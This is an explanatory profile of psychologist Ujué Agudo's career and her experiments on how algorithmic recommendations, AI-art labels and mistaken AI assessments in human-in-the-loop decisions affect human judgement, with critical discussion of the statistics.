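# Ujué Agudo: career and research on human deference to algorithms

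## Career: from digital design at Biko to research on algorithms

Ujué Agudo Díaz is a psychologist in Pamplona, in northern Spain, who runs experiments on how far people let algorithms shape their choices. Agudo designed digital products before moving into research. Since finishing a doctoral thesis in September 2021, Agudo has held research posts at Bikolabs, the laboratory of the Pamplona design firm Biko, and at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, in psychologist Helena Matute's group. In 2024 Agudo and Karlos g. Liberal, a colleague at Bikolabs, published a book arguing that people are losing their autonomy to technology that decides for them.

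### Four terms

In the doctoral thesis *La influencia de los algoritmos en las decisiones y juicios humanos* ("The influence of algorithms on human decisions and judgements"), Agudo Díaz (2021) uses "algorithm" only for software that can learn from experience. Human experts wrote the rules for older programs, whereas an AI algorithm derives them from data and a desired result.

Four other terms recur in Agudo's field and are easy to confuse. *Automation bias* means accepting an automated system's advice even when it is wrong, without looking for or weighing contrary information. For example, a driver follows the satnav into a street despite a "road closed" sign in plain view. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, as when someone ignores a neighbour's warning of rain but takes an umbrella because an app predicts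 the same shower. *Algorithm aversion* means distrusting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's, as when a commuter who has seen a route planner fail once relies instead on a colleague's worse guesses about traffic. *Human-in-the-loop* describes a decision process in which a system gives an assessment and a person must confirm or change it. For example, a bank's software flags a card payment as suspicious, and an employee decides whether to block it.

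Human-in-the-loop describes how an organisation arranges the work, while the other three terms describe what people do with advice, whether or not they work within such an arrangement. Automation bias always involves bad advice, but appreciation need not involve any mistake, because the app may well be a better forecaster than the neighbour. A researcher can detect appreciation by giving two groups identical advice and changing only the name of the adviser. Detecting automation bias requires wrong advice and participants who are in a position to notice the error. Someone can give the app more weight than the neighbour and still stop at the closed road. And someone who follows a machine's wrong advice might have followed a person's just as readily, in which case the mistake has little to do with the advice coming from a machine.

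Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion can both be real, in different tasks or different people. In *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez, Agudo and Matute (2022) claim only that people might prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human one in some contexts. They suggest this is partly because people think of algorithms as mathematics. In a study they cite, more than 80% of participants defined an algorithm in terms such as equation, calculation, logic or formula, and people often assume that statistical methods beat human judgement.

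In the thesis, Agudo uses a related idea, the "machine heuristic" of the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. This is a mental shortcut that leads people to assume a machine is unbiased, accurate and objective, and also cold and inflexible. Agudo cites two studies as evidence. In an experiment published in 2019, Waddell found that people considered automated news sources more credible and impartial than human journalists. In a 2007 study, Pan and colleagues showed participants lists of Google results and varied the position of the most relevant one. Participants still usually chose the first result.

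Waddell's result is a fairly clear case of appreciation. Pan's is harder to interpret. Agudo attributes it to trust in the search engine, but Martínez and colleagues use people's habit of clicking the first results to illustrate the primacy effect, the advantage of whatever comes first in a sequence. Both could contribute. If trust in Google were the only cause, the habit should weaken when the same list carries an unknown name, whereas a pure effect of order should persist.

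### Biko and Bikolabs

Biko dates from 2006, when two service companies merged. Diego Cenzano had founded one of them, New Media Publishing, in the early days of the web. He was Biko's chief executive, and the firm had about 80 people, when Invest in Navarra, the regional investment agency, interviewed him for *Biko* (undated). The firm specialises in the part of a digital service that the customer sees, such as a mobile banking app or an online shop, and its clients include banks, insurers, hotel chains and museums. Cenzano's examples include the web platform of Openbank, an online bank with sites in eleven countries, and "Rethinking Guernica", a Webby-winning project with the Reina Sofía Museum about Picasso's painting. In June 2022 Jakala, an Italian digital consultancy, bought a majority of the company. More than 75 staff came with it, according to Invest in Navarra's *Biko, a technology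 company based in Navarra joins the Italian group Jakala* (2022).

Much of this work consists of studying people. In the interview, Cenzano explains that Biko's teams try to understand customers, "what they buy and why they buy", to make purchases easier and more satisfying. About two years after the sale, in the prologue to Agudo Díaz and Liberal's *El algoritmo paternalista* (2024), Cenzano describes the same work more uneasily. Cenzano writes that Agudo and Liberal have lived through the digital revolution almost from its beginnings and have experimented for years with persuasive applications and content. These lead people to make decisions in a setting whose rules the designer has sometimes fixed beforehand, and they inevitably narrow people's room to act. Cenzano adds that the two then learned through research how deep the effects go.

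That is the closest available explanation of how Agudo came to the subject. It comes from the head of the firm rather than from Agudo, but the thesis is consistent with it. The title of its second chapter translates as "Algorithmic recommendation as a persuasive tool", and Agudo divides recommendations into explicit ones, which openly tell the user what the algorithm advises, and covert ones, which steer the user without saying so. A designer of online shops would know both kinds from practice. No public source has been found for Agudo's degrees before the doctorate, the year Agudo joined Biko or Agudo's first job there.

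Bikolabs, Biko's research laboratory, existed by September 2021, when Agudo thanked "Karlos", a colleague there, in the thesis. No founding date or staff count has turned up. The laboratory's purpose is clearer from the acknowledgements to the book, where Agudo Díaz and Liberal describe several years of trying to understand how technology runs through people's lives and present the book as a collection of part of that research. They name a dozen or so people who helped the laboratory or the book, which suggests a small core with many occasional contributors.

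They also thank a "Diego", surely Cenzano, for believing in the project from the start and respecting its autonomy. That autonomy matters because Biko makes its money from interfaces that guide customers, and Agudo studies, often critically, what such guidance does to people. A reader may fairly ask whether the employer has a say in the results, and the only testimony on this comes from Agudo and her co-authors. It is some reassurance that Agudo did the thesis within projects funded by the Spanish State Research Agency and the Basque Government, through grants to Matute, and that the university's ethics board reviewed the research.

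### Labpsico and the doctorate

Matute's group is called Labpsico, short for Laboratorio de psicología experimental, the name listed in the University of Deusto's *catalogo oferta cientifica*. Agudo belonged to it before becoming a doctoral student there. In the thesis acknowledgements, Agudo thanks Matute for allowing this, the other members for answering questions despite the distance between the laboratory in Bilbao and Biko in Pamplona, and the people at Biko for help in combining "both worlds".

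It is uncertain when Agudo entered research. The University of Deusto lists Agudo as a member of a project of Matute's that ran from 30 December 2016 to 29 December 2020, but the list does not show when each member joined. The ethics board's approval for the thesis is numbered ETK-7/18-19, which suggests the academic year 2018–19, so Agudo was probably planning the experiments by then, about two years before the thesis was ready.

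That earlier project studied pseudoscience and causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. It had no obvious connection to computers, but its link to algorithms is cognitive bias, a systematic error that most people make under certain conditions. Martínez and colleagues explain heuristics and biases as two sides of one phenomenon. A heuristic is a shortcut that saves effort and usually works, but it produces errors when conditions change and people go on using it. Because these errors are predictable, psychologists can provoke them in experiments. Someone who has learned to trust calculators, and then trusts a recommendation with no good basis, would be making this kind of error. Labpsico had long experience with such experiments, as Agudo did with digital products.

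Agudo also saw a gap in psychological research on algorithms. In a Web of Science search on 21 September 2021 for that year's articles on "algorithm" and "decision making", psychology ranked 21st among subject areas, with 105 articles. In March 2022 Martínez and colleagues searched for "algorithm behavior" and found 51% of the references in computer science and 7% in the behavioural sciences. Agudo complains in the thesis that much of the public debate concerned distant or hypothetical cases, such as fully self-driving cars, while people were already taking advice from algorithms on films, news, jobs and partners.

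The gap was probably narrower than these counts suggest. Psychologists who study pilots and control rooms tend to write about "automation" and "decision aids", so a search for "algorithm" misses much of their work. The concept of automation bias comes from that older literature. Research on ordinary people choosing a candidate or someone to date was scarcer, and Agudo's nine doctoral experiments covered those choices as well as art. They showed, among other things, that a recommendation from a supposed algorithm can by itself shift a choice.

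Agudo wrote the thesis in the first person plural, explaining that it was teamwork, and the same few collaborators appear from then on. Helena Matute supervised it and has co-written every journal article and conference paper that Deusto lists for Agudo. Agudo credits Karlos g. Liberal, a colleague at Bikolabs, with enriching the thinking behind the thesis and treating its experiments as a shared concern. Liberal later co-wrote the book and a 2024 article. Miren Arrese also co-wrote that article and is very likely the "Miren" from Biko whom Agudo thanks for taking part in the last two experiments of the thesis. Naroa Martínez, a member of Labpsico, is the first author of the 2022 review of cognitive biases in AI.

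While Agudo's experiments test how algorithms affect human judgement, the review examines how errors in human judgement get into algorithms. Martínez and colleagues argue that these errors can enter when people collect the data, when they build and test the model, and when users interact with it. One example is representativeness bias, the habit of judging whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. Developers in rich countries gather photographs mostly of people from rich countries and take them to represent everyone. The review cites a study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender, in which up to 86% of the people in some of the datasets were white and the risk of misclassifying a Black woman was 34%. For the testing stage, it cites Çalikli and Bener, who found that testers' confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that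 one is right, predicted between 60% and 93% of the defects in software from two companies.

The second example supports the argument better than the first because Çalikli and Bener examined the testers' bias and related it to the defects. The evidence in the photograph example is a lopsided dataset and a lopsided error rate. A developer could produce both just by using the pictures that were easiest to get, without any mistaken idea of what a typical human looks like.

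### Papers, talks and posts since 2021

| Date | Work | Written with |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 May 2021 | Conference paper, "The Influence of Algorithms on Political Decisions" | Matute |
| 2021 | Article in *PLoS ONE*, "The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions" | Matute |
| 16 November 2021 | Conference paper in Spain, "Algorithms can influence our political and dating decisions" | Matute |
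| 2022 | Article in *Revista Internacional de los Estudios Vascos*, "Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence" | Martínez, Matute |
| 1 December 2023 | Conference paper in Spain on how a biased AI system for supporting decisions affects a human-in-the-loop process | Matute |
| 21–26 July 2024 | Conference paper in Prague on how the order of presenting mistaken AI support affects a human-in-the-loop process | Matute |
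| 2024 | Article in *Cognitive Research: Principles and Implications*, "The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process" | Liberal, Arrese, Matute |
| November 2024 | Book, *El algoritmo paternalista* | Liberal |

All but the last entry come from the University of Deusto's profile of Agudo. The titles show a change of subject after the doctorate. In the 2021 experiments, voters and people looking for a date were free to accept or ignore an algorithm's suggestion. By the end of 2023, participants had a duty to check a system's output, which was wrong. The Prague paper also examines whether it matters when in the process people receive the mistaken support. The 2024 article is the first in the list with co-authors from Agudo's circle at Biko as well as from Deusto.

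Agudo holds postdoctoral posts at Bikolabs and Deusto at the same time, though their start dates have not been found. At Deusto, Agudo and Martínez are two of the eight members of a Labpsico project that Matute leads and the Basque Government's education department funds (reference IT1696-22). The project began on 1 January 2022, and its closing date was 31 December 2025. The latest dated evidence for the Bikolabs post is the November 2024 book, in which Agudo and Liberal thank those who have kept the laboratory going.

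Apart from the Basque project, no talk, interview, article or new grant from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. This is weak evidence that Agudo has been inactive. Deusto's profile lists no paper after 2024, but it also omits the book, so it may be out of date.

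## Can an algorithm's recommendation change a choice? The doctoral experiments

Most of Agudo's doctoral experiments test either *explicit* recommendations or *covert* ones, which exploit a known bias in human judgement. Agudo cites earlier examples of both. Banker and Khetani (2019) had people choose between six portable phone batteries. Only 9% picked a clearly inferior one without advice, but 49% did when an algorithm recommended it. Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested covert influence during the 2014 Indian election by reordering the results of a Google-like search tool so that the first pages favoured one candidate. They reported that this tilted the vote in 20% of cases.

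Agudo chose to study explicit and covert recommendation because both leave the final decision to the person. Software can also influence people without leaving them that decision, for instance by playing the next video automatically or filtering what they see. Seven of the nine experiments in the thesis deal with decisions that follow a recommendation. For these, Agudo invented the algorithm and, for ethical reasons, the candidates, using photographs from public databases.

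### A voting experiment, step by step

For Experiment 1, Agudo recruited 441 people through Twitter. They gave their age, gender and political leaning, then took a sham personality test. Some of its questions came from a test of political views, and others from a defunct website that claimed to infer people's tastes from their opinions on crisps or bumper cars. Everyone then received the same report, worded so vaguely that most people would recognise themselves in it. Psychologists call this tendency the Forer effect, after a 1949 demonstration. Participants rated the report's accuracy at 6.7 out of 9 on average.

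Next, they viewed 32 faces of supposed politicians from another country, for one second each. Participants read that the system needed this step to analyse their preferences, but its only purpose was to make the algorithm more believable. They then saw eight new faces for two seconds each, and after each one rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to vote for that person. For half of the participants, four of the eight faces carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility", while the other half saw no badges. Agudo varied which faces carried the badges from one participant to the next, so that a face's attractiveness could not explain the result.

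Experiment 2, the covert version, replaced the badges with the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have seen before. Four of the faces appeared four times each in the viewing stage, mixed in with 16 others, and then again among the eight that participants rated. The instructions did not mention that the algorithm favoured anyone.

### Voting and dating

*The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) reports four of the first five experiments. The experiment numbers below follow the thesis, where the article's Experiment 4 is Experiment 5. In the dating experiments, participants rated how willing they were to message someone, and the repeated faces appeared five times each.

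The effect size *d* is the gap between the ratings of favoured and other faces, divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. An asterisk marks a difference that Agudo counted as statistically significant.

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | Effect of the badge (*d*) | Effect of repetition (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 441 | Voting | 0.56* | – |
| 2 | 218 | Voting | – | 0.11 |
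| 3 | 280 | Dating | 0.24 | 0.24* |
| 4 | 180 | Dating | 0.02 | 0.33* |
| 5 | 202 of 400 | Voting | 0.49* | 0.26 |
| 5 | 198 of 400 | Dating | 0.21 | 0.41* |
| 6 | 300 | Voting | 0.31* with the personality report, 0.22* without | – |
| 7 | 240 | Dating | 0.20* as an objective task, 0.02 as a subjective one | – |

The badge clearly affected ratings in Experiment 1. Participants who saw no badges rated the same two sets of faces alike (*d* = −0.02). Repetition had little effect in Experiment 2, where the politicians' average rating rose only from 4.34 to 4.45. Agudo and Matute report a one-sided *p* value of .058, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value would be about .12, so the result is further from significance than .058 suggests.

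Experiment 3, on dating, gives no reason on its own to think that repetition works better than a badge on a dating site. Repetition had a significant effect and the badge did not, seemingly the reverse of the voting results, but the two effects were the same size (0.24) and the test of whether the groups differed fell short of significance (*p* = .087). Agudo and Matute also list several other changes since the voting experiments, including the language, the recruitment method, the number of repetitions and the lack of a time limit.

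Experiment 4 repeated the dating study with more modern photographs. Repetition again had an effect and the badge had none, but 44% of the people in the badge group said they had not noticed a badge, compared with 22% in the earlier experiments. The results also depended on which faces played which role. Agudo judged these problems serious enough to call for a new experiment. The article leaves out Experiment 4, but this does little to favour its conclusions, since the result pointed the same way as the others.

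### Does the kind of decision matter?

A badge might be equally effective in voting and dating even if its effect is statistically significant only in voting. Finding out requires testing the difference between the two effects, preferably within a single experiment. Experiment 5 did this with 400 people in four groups: voting with badges, voting with repetition, dating with badges and dating with repetition.

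The crucial test is the three-way interaction, which showed that the advantage of the badge over repetition depended on the kind of decision (*F*(1, 396) = 5.61, *p* = .018). This supports a contrast between voting and dating, but the interaction is small and Agudo had not preregistered it by recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data. Only Experiments 6, 7 and 9 were preregistered.

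The usual summary, that explicit recommendation works for voting and covert recommendation for dating, overstates the results. The other two combinations also had effects in the predicted direction, of 0.26 and 0.21, but they missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, their *t* values of 2.27 and 2.80 correspond to *p* values of about .02 and .005. A footnote in the thesis, absent from the article, gives a simpler test of each group separately, in which all four effects are significant.

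The published *t* values also allow a rough check on each half of the contrast. The test of whether the badge had a larger effect for politicians than for dates gives about *t* = 1.5 (*p* = .14), and the test of whether repetition had a larger effect for dates than for politicians gives about *t* = 1.9 (*p* = .06). Neither difference is statistically significant alone, although the crossover as a whole is. The most natural reading is that both methods have some effect on both decisions, with the badge relatively stronger for voting and repetition for dating. The evidence that repetition affects voting is the weakest, because the effect in Experiment 2 was very small.

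### Does the algorithm have to seem clever?

Agudo had assumed that people would follow the badge only if they trusted the algorithm, and that the sham test and report created this trust. The preregistered Experiment 6 tested this assumption. All 300 participants rated politicians with and without badges, but half did not get the personality questions or the report.

The badge still raised ratings among participants who received the report. They gave the badged politicians 5.63 on average and the others 5.23. Participants without the report gave 5.45 and 5.16, and the gap between the two groups of participants was well within chance (*p* = .48), which contradicted Agudo's hypothesis. The report did change what people said about algorithms. Those who received it trusted political algorithms more at the end than at the start, and they rated the algorithm higher for meeting their expectations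 (6.13 against 5.16).

This may be the most useful result in the thesis. People's stated trust went up, but their susceptibility to the badge stayed much the same, so a survey of trust could poorly predict how far people follow recommendations. Experiment 6 is also the best confirmation that the badge changes voting preferences, although the effect was only about half as large as in Experiment 1.

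It is less clear that the *algorithm* swayed participants, because no group saw the same badge with a friend's or a newspaper's name on it. Agudo concedes that other kinds of influence might work as well and says the aim was only to find out whether a recommendation could sway people. The algorithm is even less necessary in the covert groups, because the mere exposure effect has been a standard finding since Zajonc's 1968 work and requires no computer.

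Following the badge is not obviously a mistake either. Someone who has seen a stranger's face for two seconds has almost no other information, and a 90% match sounds relevant. The experiments therefore do not demonstrate automation bias.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Agudo and Matute suggest that a badge might influence dating choices less than voting choices because voting seems more objective, and people are readier to take a machine's advice on objective matters. The idea comes from work on algorithm aversion by Castelo and colleagues (2019), who asked people to rate the objectivity of various tasks out of 100. Recommending a romantic partner scored 26, composing a song 30, and predicting an election result 57. Agudo treats the election prediction as the closest match to the voting experiments. The match is not very close, because a forecast of who will win can turn out right or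 wrong, whereas a decision about whom to support depends largely on what the voter wants.

In Experiment 7, Agudo tried to change how people saw the dating task. One group read that algorithms are good at objective tasks, such as predicting share prices, and that matching couples depends on data and rules. The other read that algorithms can now handle intuitive tasks, such as writing poetry, and that matching couples depends on intuition. Everyone then rated dating candidates, half of whom had badges. Agudo predicted that the badge would influence ratings in the second group, because its members had read that algorithms have the right skills for a subjective task.

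The opposite happened. In the objective group, the badged candidates scored 5.15 against 4.85 for the others, a significant difference. In the subjective group, they scored 5.19 against 5.16. Agudo concludes that presenting a task as objective seems to make the algorithm's recommendation more persuasive, and warns that this could make citizens more vulnerable when companies present complex human judgements as calculations. But the direct comparison of the two groups was not significant (*p* = .095), so the experiment does not establish that the description made any difference. The experiment also changed both what participants read about algorithms and what they read about dating, so even a clear result would not have shown which mattered.

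### Judging art by an AI

The last two experiments test whether people value a work less when they know an AI made it, and involve no recommendation. Both appear in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* (Agudo, Arrese and colleagues, 2022). Earlier researchers had mostly compared works by people with different works by machines, so a lower rating could simply mean the work was worse. Agudo and colleagues gave everyone the same AI-made piece and changed only the artist's name.

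In Experiment 8, 249 people in Spain watched a video of a piano improvisation accompanied by a painting that took shape in time with the music. The work was a digital installation by Karlos Liberal. Some participants read that the artist was an AI, and others read that the artists were two people, whose names were invented. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who believed the artists were human reported more emotion (4.09 against 3.17) and credited the artists with more sensitivity (5.84 against 4.03).

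In Experiment 9, which was preregistered, Agudo and colleagues had 250 people listen to a piano piece by Music Transformer, an AI system. Participants who thought the artist was human again gave higher ratings for sensitivity (6.90 against 5.53), and they also rated the quality of the piece higher (7.33 against 6.33). The effect on emotion was not significant on the question from Experiment 8. On a longer scale of aesthetic emotions, it was significant only by a one-sided test; the two-sided *p* value would be about .09.

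Agudo and colleagues interpret all these results as a cognitive bias against AI artists. That is reasonable for the quality ratings, because the music was identical. The sensitivity ratings are harder to call a bias. The researchers deliberately left "sensitivity" undefined, so someone who believes that software feels nothing may just be answering literally when rating its sensitivity.

At the end of Experiment 9, Agudo and colleagues told participants who believed the artist was human that it was an AI, and told those who believed it was an AI that it was human. The first group lowered their sensitivity rating from 6.90 to 5.62, while the second group barely changed theirs. This does not match the paper's discussion, where Agudo and colleagues write that participants changed their minds on discovering a human author. Perhaps people withdraw credit from an artist more readily than they restore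 it, or perhaps those first told about an AI did not believe the correction. Reported emotion did not change in either group, which fits the idea that the label affects what people think of the artist more than what they feel while listening.

The label may matter more as AI-generated works become harder to recognize. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, an article on responses to AI-generated art, cites research in which readers struggled to tell machine-made poetry from human poetry, although people in a 2025 study still did better than chance at identifying synthetic images.

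### From a fake algorithm to real ones

Agudo and Matute argue from the voting and dating experiments that if such a crude fake algorithm could sway people without any real profiling, the sophisticated algorithms of daily life "can surely exert a much stronger influence". They point out that internet companies hold data on millions of people and run experiments on them every day, keeping whatever works, while an academic laboratory has to find its settings by slow trial and error. In the thesis, Agudo also cites Matz and colleagues (2017), who reported that Facebook advertisements worked better when the wording fitted the reader's psychological profile.

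This is plausible, but "surely" is too strong, because the experiments left out nearly everything that competes with a recommendation in real life. Agudo and Matute omitted the candidates' parties because party is probably the strongest influence on a vote, and they doubt that their algorithm could have won over a committed left-winger or right-winger. A real platform may have a stronger influence, but it competes with party loyalty, friends and years of news, and the experiments don't show which would matter more. Agudo and Matute answer a related objection, that nothing was at stake for the participants, by noting that this was equally true of every group. That supports the comparison between the groups but not extrapolation to a real election, where people have reasons to think twice.

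Experiment 6 does not support the inference that personalised algorithms would influence people more than crude ones either, because apparent personal tailoring made no detectable difference. Nobody received genuine tailoring, so the experiment cannot rule out that it has an effect. Agudo is inconsistent on this point in the thesis. In one passage Agudo writes only that the results do not exclude a much greater influence by real algorithms, which is fair, but in another Agudo calls that greater influence clear. Agudo also notes that no published study had shown that Cambridge Analytica, the firm accused of using Facebook data to target undecided voters, had been effective.

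Newer experiments make it much easier to believe that AI can sway voters, though they test a different method, chatbots that argue with people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,198 participants, some of whom discussed immigration with a chatbot while others watched a video of a human advocate. Agudo's experiments lack this kind of human comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives the result of such a comparison in its title.

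Agudo's participants only rated how willing they would be to vote or send a message, and a shift in attitude does not always lead to action. Earlier studies had found that AI could shift attitudes by 10 percentage points or more, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with an AI also had sizeable effects on political behaviour. Agudo and Matute were right to expect stronger persuasion from more capable systems. But chatbots give people reasons, which Agudo's badge did not, so these results do not show how much more persuasive a recommendation becomes when the algorithm behind it has real information about the user.

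## Do people correct a mistaken AI? The experiments on judging defendants

The doctoral experiments left people free to ignore the algorithm, but officials in a human-in-the-loop process have to check its output. They usually see that output first and never have to form their own opinion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment makes people more accurate when the AI is wrong.

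Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this. Green and Chen (2019) had people estimate how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be rearrested. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion followed it less often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that answering first acts as a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think a problem through before they can take a shortcut.

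### RisCanvi and the meaning of agreement

Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia uses to estimate the risk that a prison inmate will reoffend. According to a 2021 article in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). The tool doesn't display this figure, so the officials probably don't know it. Agudo and colleagues think the two figures together suggest that officials comply with the tool too often.

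The figures do not prove it, because the 18% concerns only inmates rated high risk, while the 3.2% covers all ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool rates 10 of 100 inmates as high risk, and that 2 of those 10 and 4 of the other 90 reoffend. Its positive predictive value is only 20%, but it has classified 88 of the 100 correctly, so an official who nearly always agreed with it would usually be right. The high-risk label would also be informative, since inmates given it reoffend more than four times as often as the rest. Agudo and colleagues themselves put the overall accuracy of systems like RisCanvi at about 66%.

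The figures also don't show whether officials had any reason to doubt the ratings that were wrong. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) include contrary evidence in their definition of automation bias. Under their definition, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction can be biased only if something, such as the instruments, contradicts it.

Officials may also agree with an algorithm for reasons other than trust. An official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs a second person to validate the change, so agreeing is less work. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk.

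### Experiment 1: three cases, one wrong assessment

In a laboratory, researchers can make the AI wrong on purpose and show every participant evidence that contradicts it. Agudo and colleagues took this evidence from ForenPsy 1.0, a bank of witness testimonies that Agudo had helped build. It contains three criminal cases (a homicide, threats and a trespass) with 15 testimonies each. Volunteers had rated how far each testimony suggested guilt or innocence, and the researchers used those ratings as the answer key. Participants read seven testimonies per case, all pointing the same way, though two were somewhat ambiguous.

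The 150 participants, all from Spain, judged three defendants with the help of a fictitious AI that rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings matched the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants did not learn its error rate. Seventy-four participants first rated the probability of guilt themselves as high, medium or low, then saw the AI's assessment and chose to confirm or modify it. The other 76 took the same two steps in reverse order. *Compliance* means confirming the AI's assessment, or choosing to modify it and then selecting the same answer.

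| Third case, with the AI wrong | Judged first (74) | Saw the AI first (76) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgement, AI not on screen | 49 (66.2%) | 28 (36.8%) |
| Right when confirming or modifying | 32 (43.2%) | 26 (34.2%) |
| Complied | 10 | 15 |
| Chose "medium" when modifying | 32 | 35 |

The paper does not give the last row, but it follows from the others, because anyone who neither complied nor answered correctly must have chosen "medium".

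The first row shows the main finding. Neither group had the AI's assessment on screen at that moment, but far fewer people were right in the group that had seen it a step earlier (*p* < .001).

The second row gives less support for judging first. After the people who judged first saw the wrong assessment, the number who were right fell from 49 to 32, and they no longer differed significantly from the other group (*p* = .256). Only 10 of them complied, so at least 7 must have changed from the right answer to "medium".

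Agudo and colleagues chose not to compare the two groups' final verdicts, though that comparison would matter most to a defendant. The table allows a rough one. The final verdict was right for 32 of the 74 participants who judged first and 28 of the 76 who saw the AI first, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ .42).

Seeing the AI's assessment first helped people in the two cases where the AI was right. Of the 76 people who saw it first, 48 (63.2%) judged both cases correctly, compared with 26 of the 74 who judged first (35.1%). When the AI was wrong, the people who judged first did better by about as much.

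### Experiment 2: nine clearer cases

Agudo and colleagues preregistered the second experiment and recruited 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico or Spain. Each judged nine cases. The AI was wrong in three of them, but never in the first, so that participants would begin with some confidence in it. The researchers generated six new cases with ChatGPT, edited them and had 52 volunteers rate the testimonies. They kept the five clearest testimonies per case, reasoning that if the AI misled people even when the verdict was obvious, the problem was serious. Participants now gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high), but still used the three-point scale to modify the AI's assessment.

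| Testimonies suggest | AI's assessment | Mean guilt rating, judged first | Mean guilt rating, saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

Seeing a wrong assessment first shifted the ratings by 9 or 10 points towards the AI's answer, a medium-sized effect in both directions (*d* = 0.53 and 0.48). On average, people became less sure of the right verdict, but their ratings stayed on the correct side of the scale.

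Ratings shifted by only 2 to 3.5 points when people saw a correct assessment first, and neither difference was significant. Agudo and colleagues conclude that the benefit found in Experiment 1 had disappeared and that correct support is "not as beneficial as it may seem". This overstates the result a little, because the test combining both kinds of testimony was significant (*p* = .022), which suggests a small benefit. Correct advice also had little room to help, because people who had read five unanimous testimonies were already fairly sure. The balance of benefit and harm could be different in hard cases, where an office has more reason to want an AI's help.

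Compliance was again low and did not depend on the order. Among those who saw the AI's assessment first, 24.2% complied in at least one of the three wrong cases, compared with 21.1% of those who judged first. With the wrong assessment on screen, 29.5% of the first group and 31.3% of the second were right in all three cases. This is a strict measure of accuracy, since someone with a two-in-three chance of being right in each case would get all three right only about 30% of the time. The published counts also imply that 61 people in each group never complied but chose "medium" at least once.

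Agudo and colleagues write that the wrong advice in Experiment 2 caused the people who had judged first to fall again to the other group's level. The experiment can't show such a fall, because these participants gave their first and second judgements on different scales. The only direct evidence for it is the drop from 49 to 32 in Experiment 1.

### Automation bias or anchoring?

These experiments found little automation bias in the strict sense of accepting a wrong assessment, but the wrong assessments still made people's judgements worse. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the cause may be *anchoring*, in which people start from the first piece of information they receive and usually adjust too little. Someone who disagrees with the AI's "high" may move down only to "medium".

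Anchoring could explain the results for people who saw the AI's verdict first. It does not easily explain why people who had already reached the right verdict then abandoned it, since their own verdict should have been the anchor. They may have treated the AI's verdict as further evidence and moved partway toward it. That would be understandable, because the AI had been right twice and they did not know its error rate. The word "modify" may also have led people to make small changes. A third group that judged each case twice without AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

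How to interpret the results depends heavily on whether "medium" counts as a wrong answer. Scoring it as wrong is defensible when every testimony points the same way, but an official who changes a mistaken "high" to "medium" has partly corrected the AI.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting accessible evidence against it, which is a kind of negligence. In the strong form, they have paid attention to that evidence and still defer to the system. At most ten people in Experiment 1 fit the strong form, by first reaching the right verdict and then complying with the wrong one. Those who changed their verdict to "medium" fit neither form.

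*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among professionals. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. That rate probably understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because it also counts the cases where the AI was right. Experts much more often moved only part of the way towards the AI's figure. On average, that figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

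More experienced experts relied less on the AI, so the results from Agudo's lay participants may not apply to professionals, although Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two groups behaved alike. The task also differs from that of prison officials who use RisCanvi. Participants judged guilt from testimony about a past event, whereas the officials have to assess what someone might do in future, usually from mixed evidence.

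The low compliance may therefore be a best case, because the mistake was easy to see. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people a task in which mistakes were hard to see: predicting American students' maths results from short profiles, with recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. Participants who could adjust the recommendations were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small ones, and their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

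### Human first, AI second

Agudo and colleagues propose changing the usual order so that a person decides first, the AI then gives a second opinion to flag possible human error, and an outside auditor or committee settles any disagreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the first step, an independent judgement before the recommendation, among the known remedies, along with requiring people to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree.

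The experiments support part of the proposal. People judged better when they had not yet seen a wrong assessment, but judging first did not protect them once they saw it, so the order alone is not enough. If anything, the results suggest recording the first judgement and sending any disagreement straight to the third party, before the first person can revise the answer. Agudo and colleagues did not test a third party.

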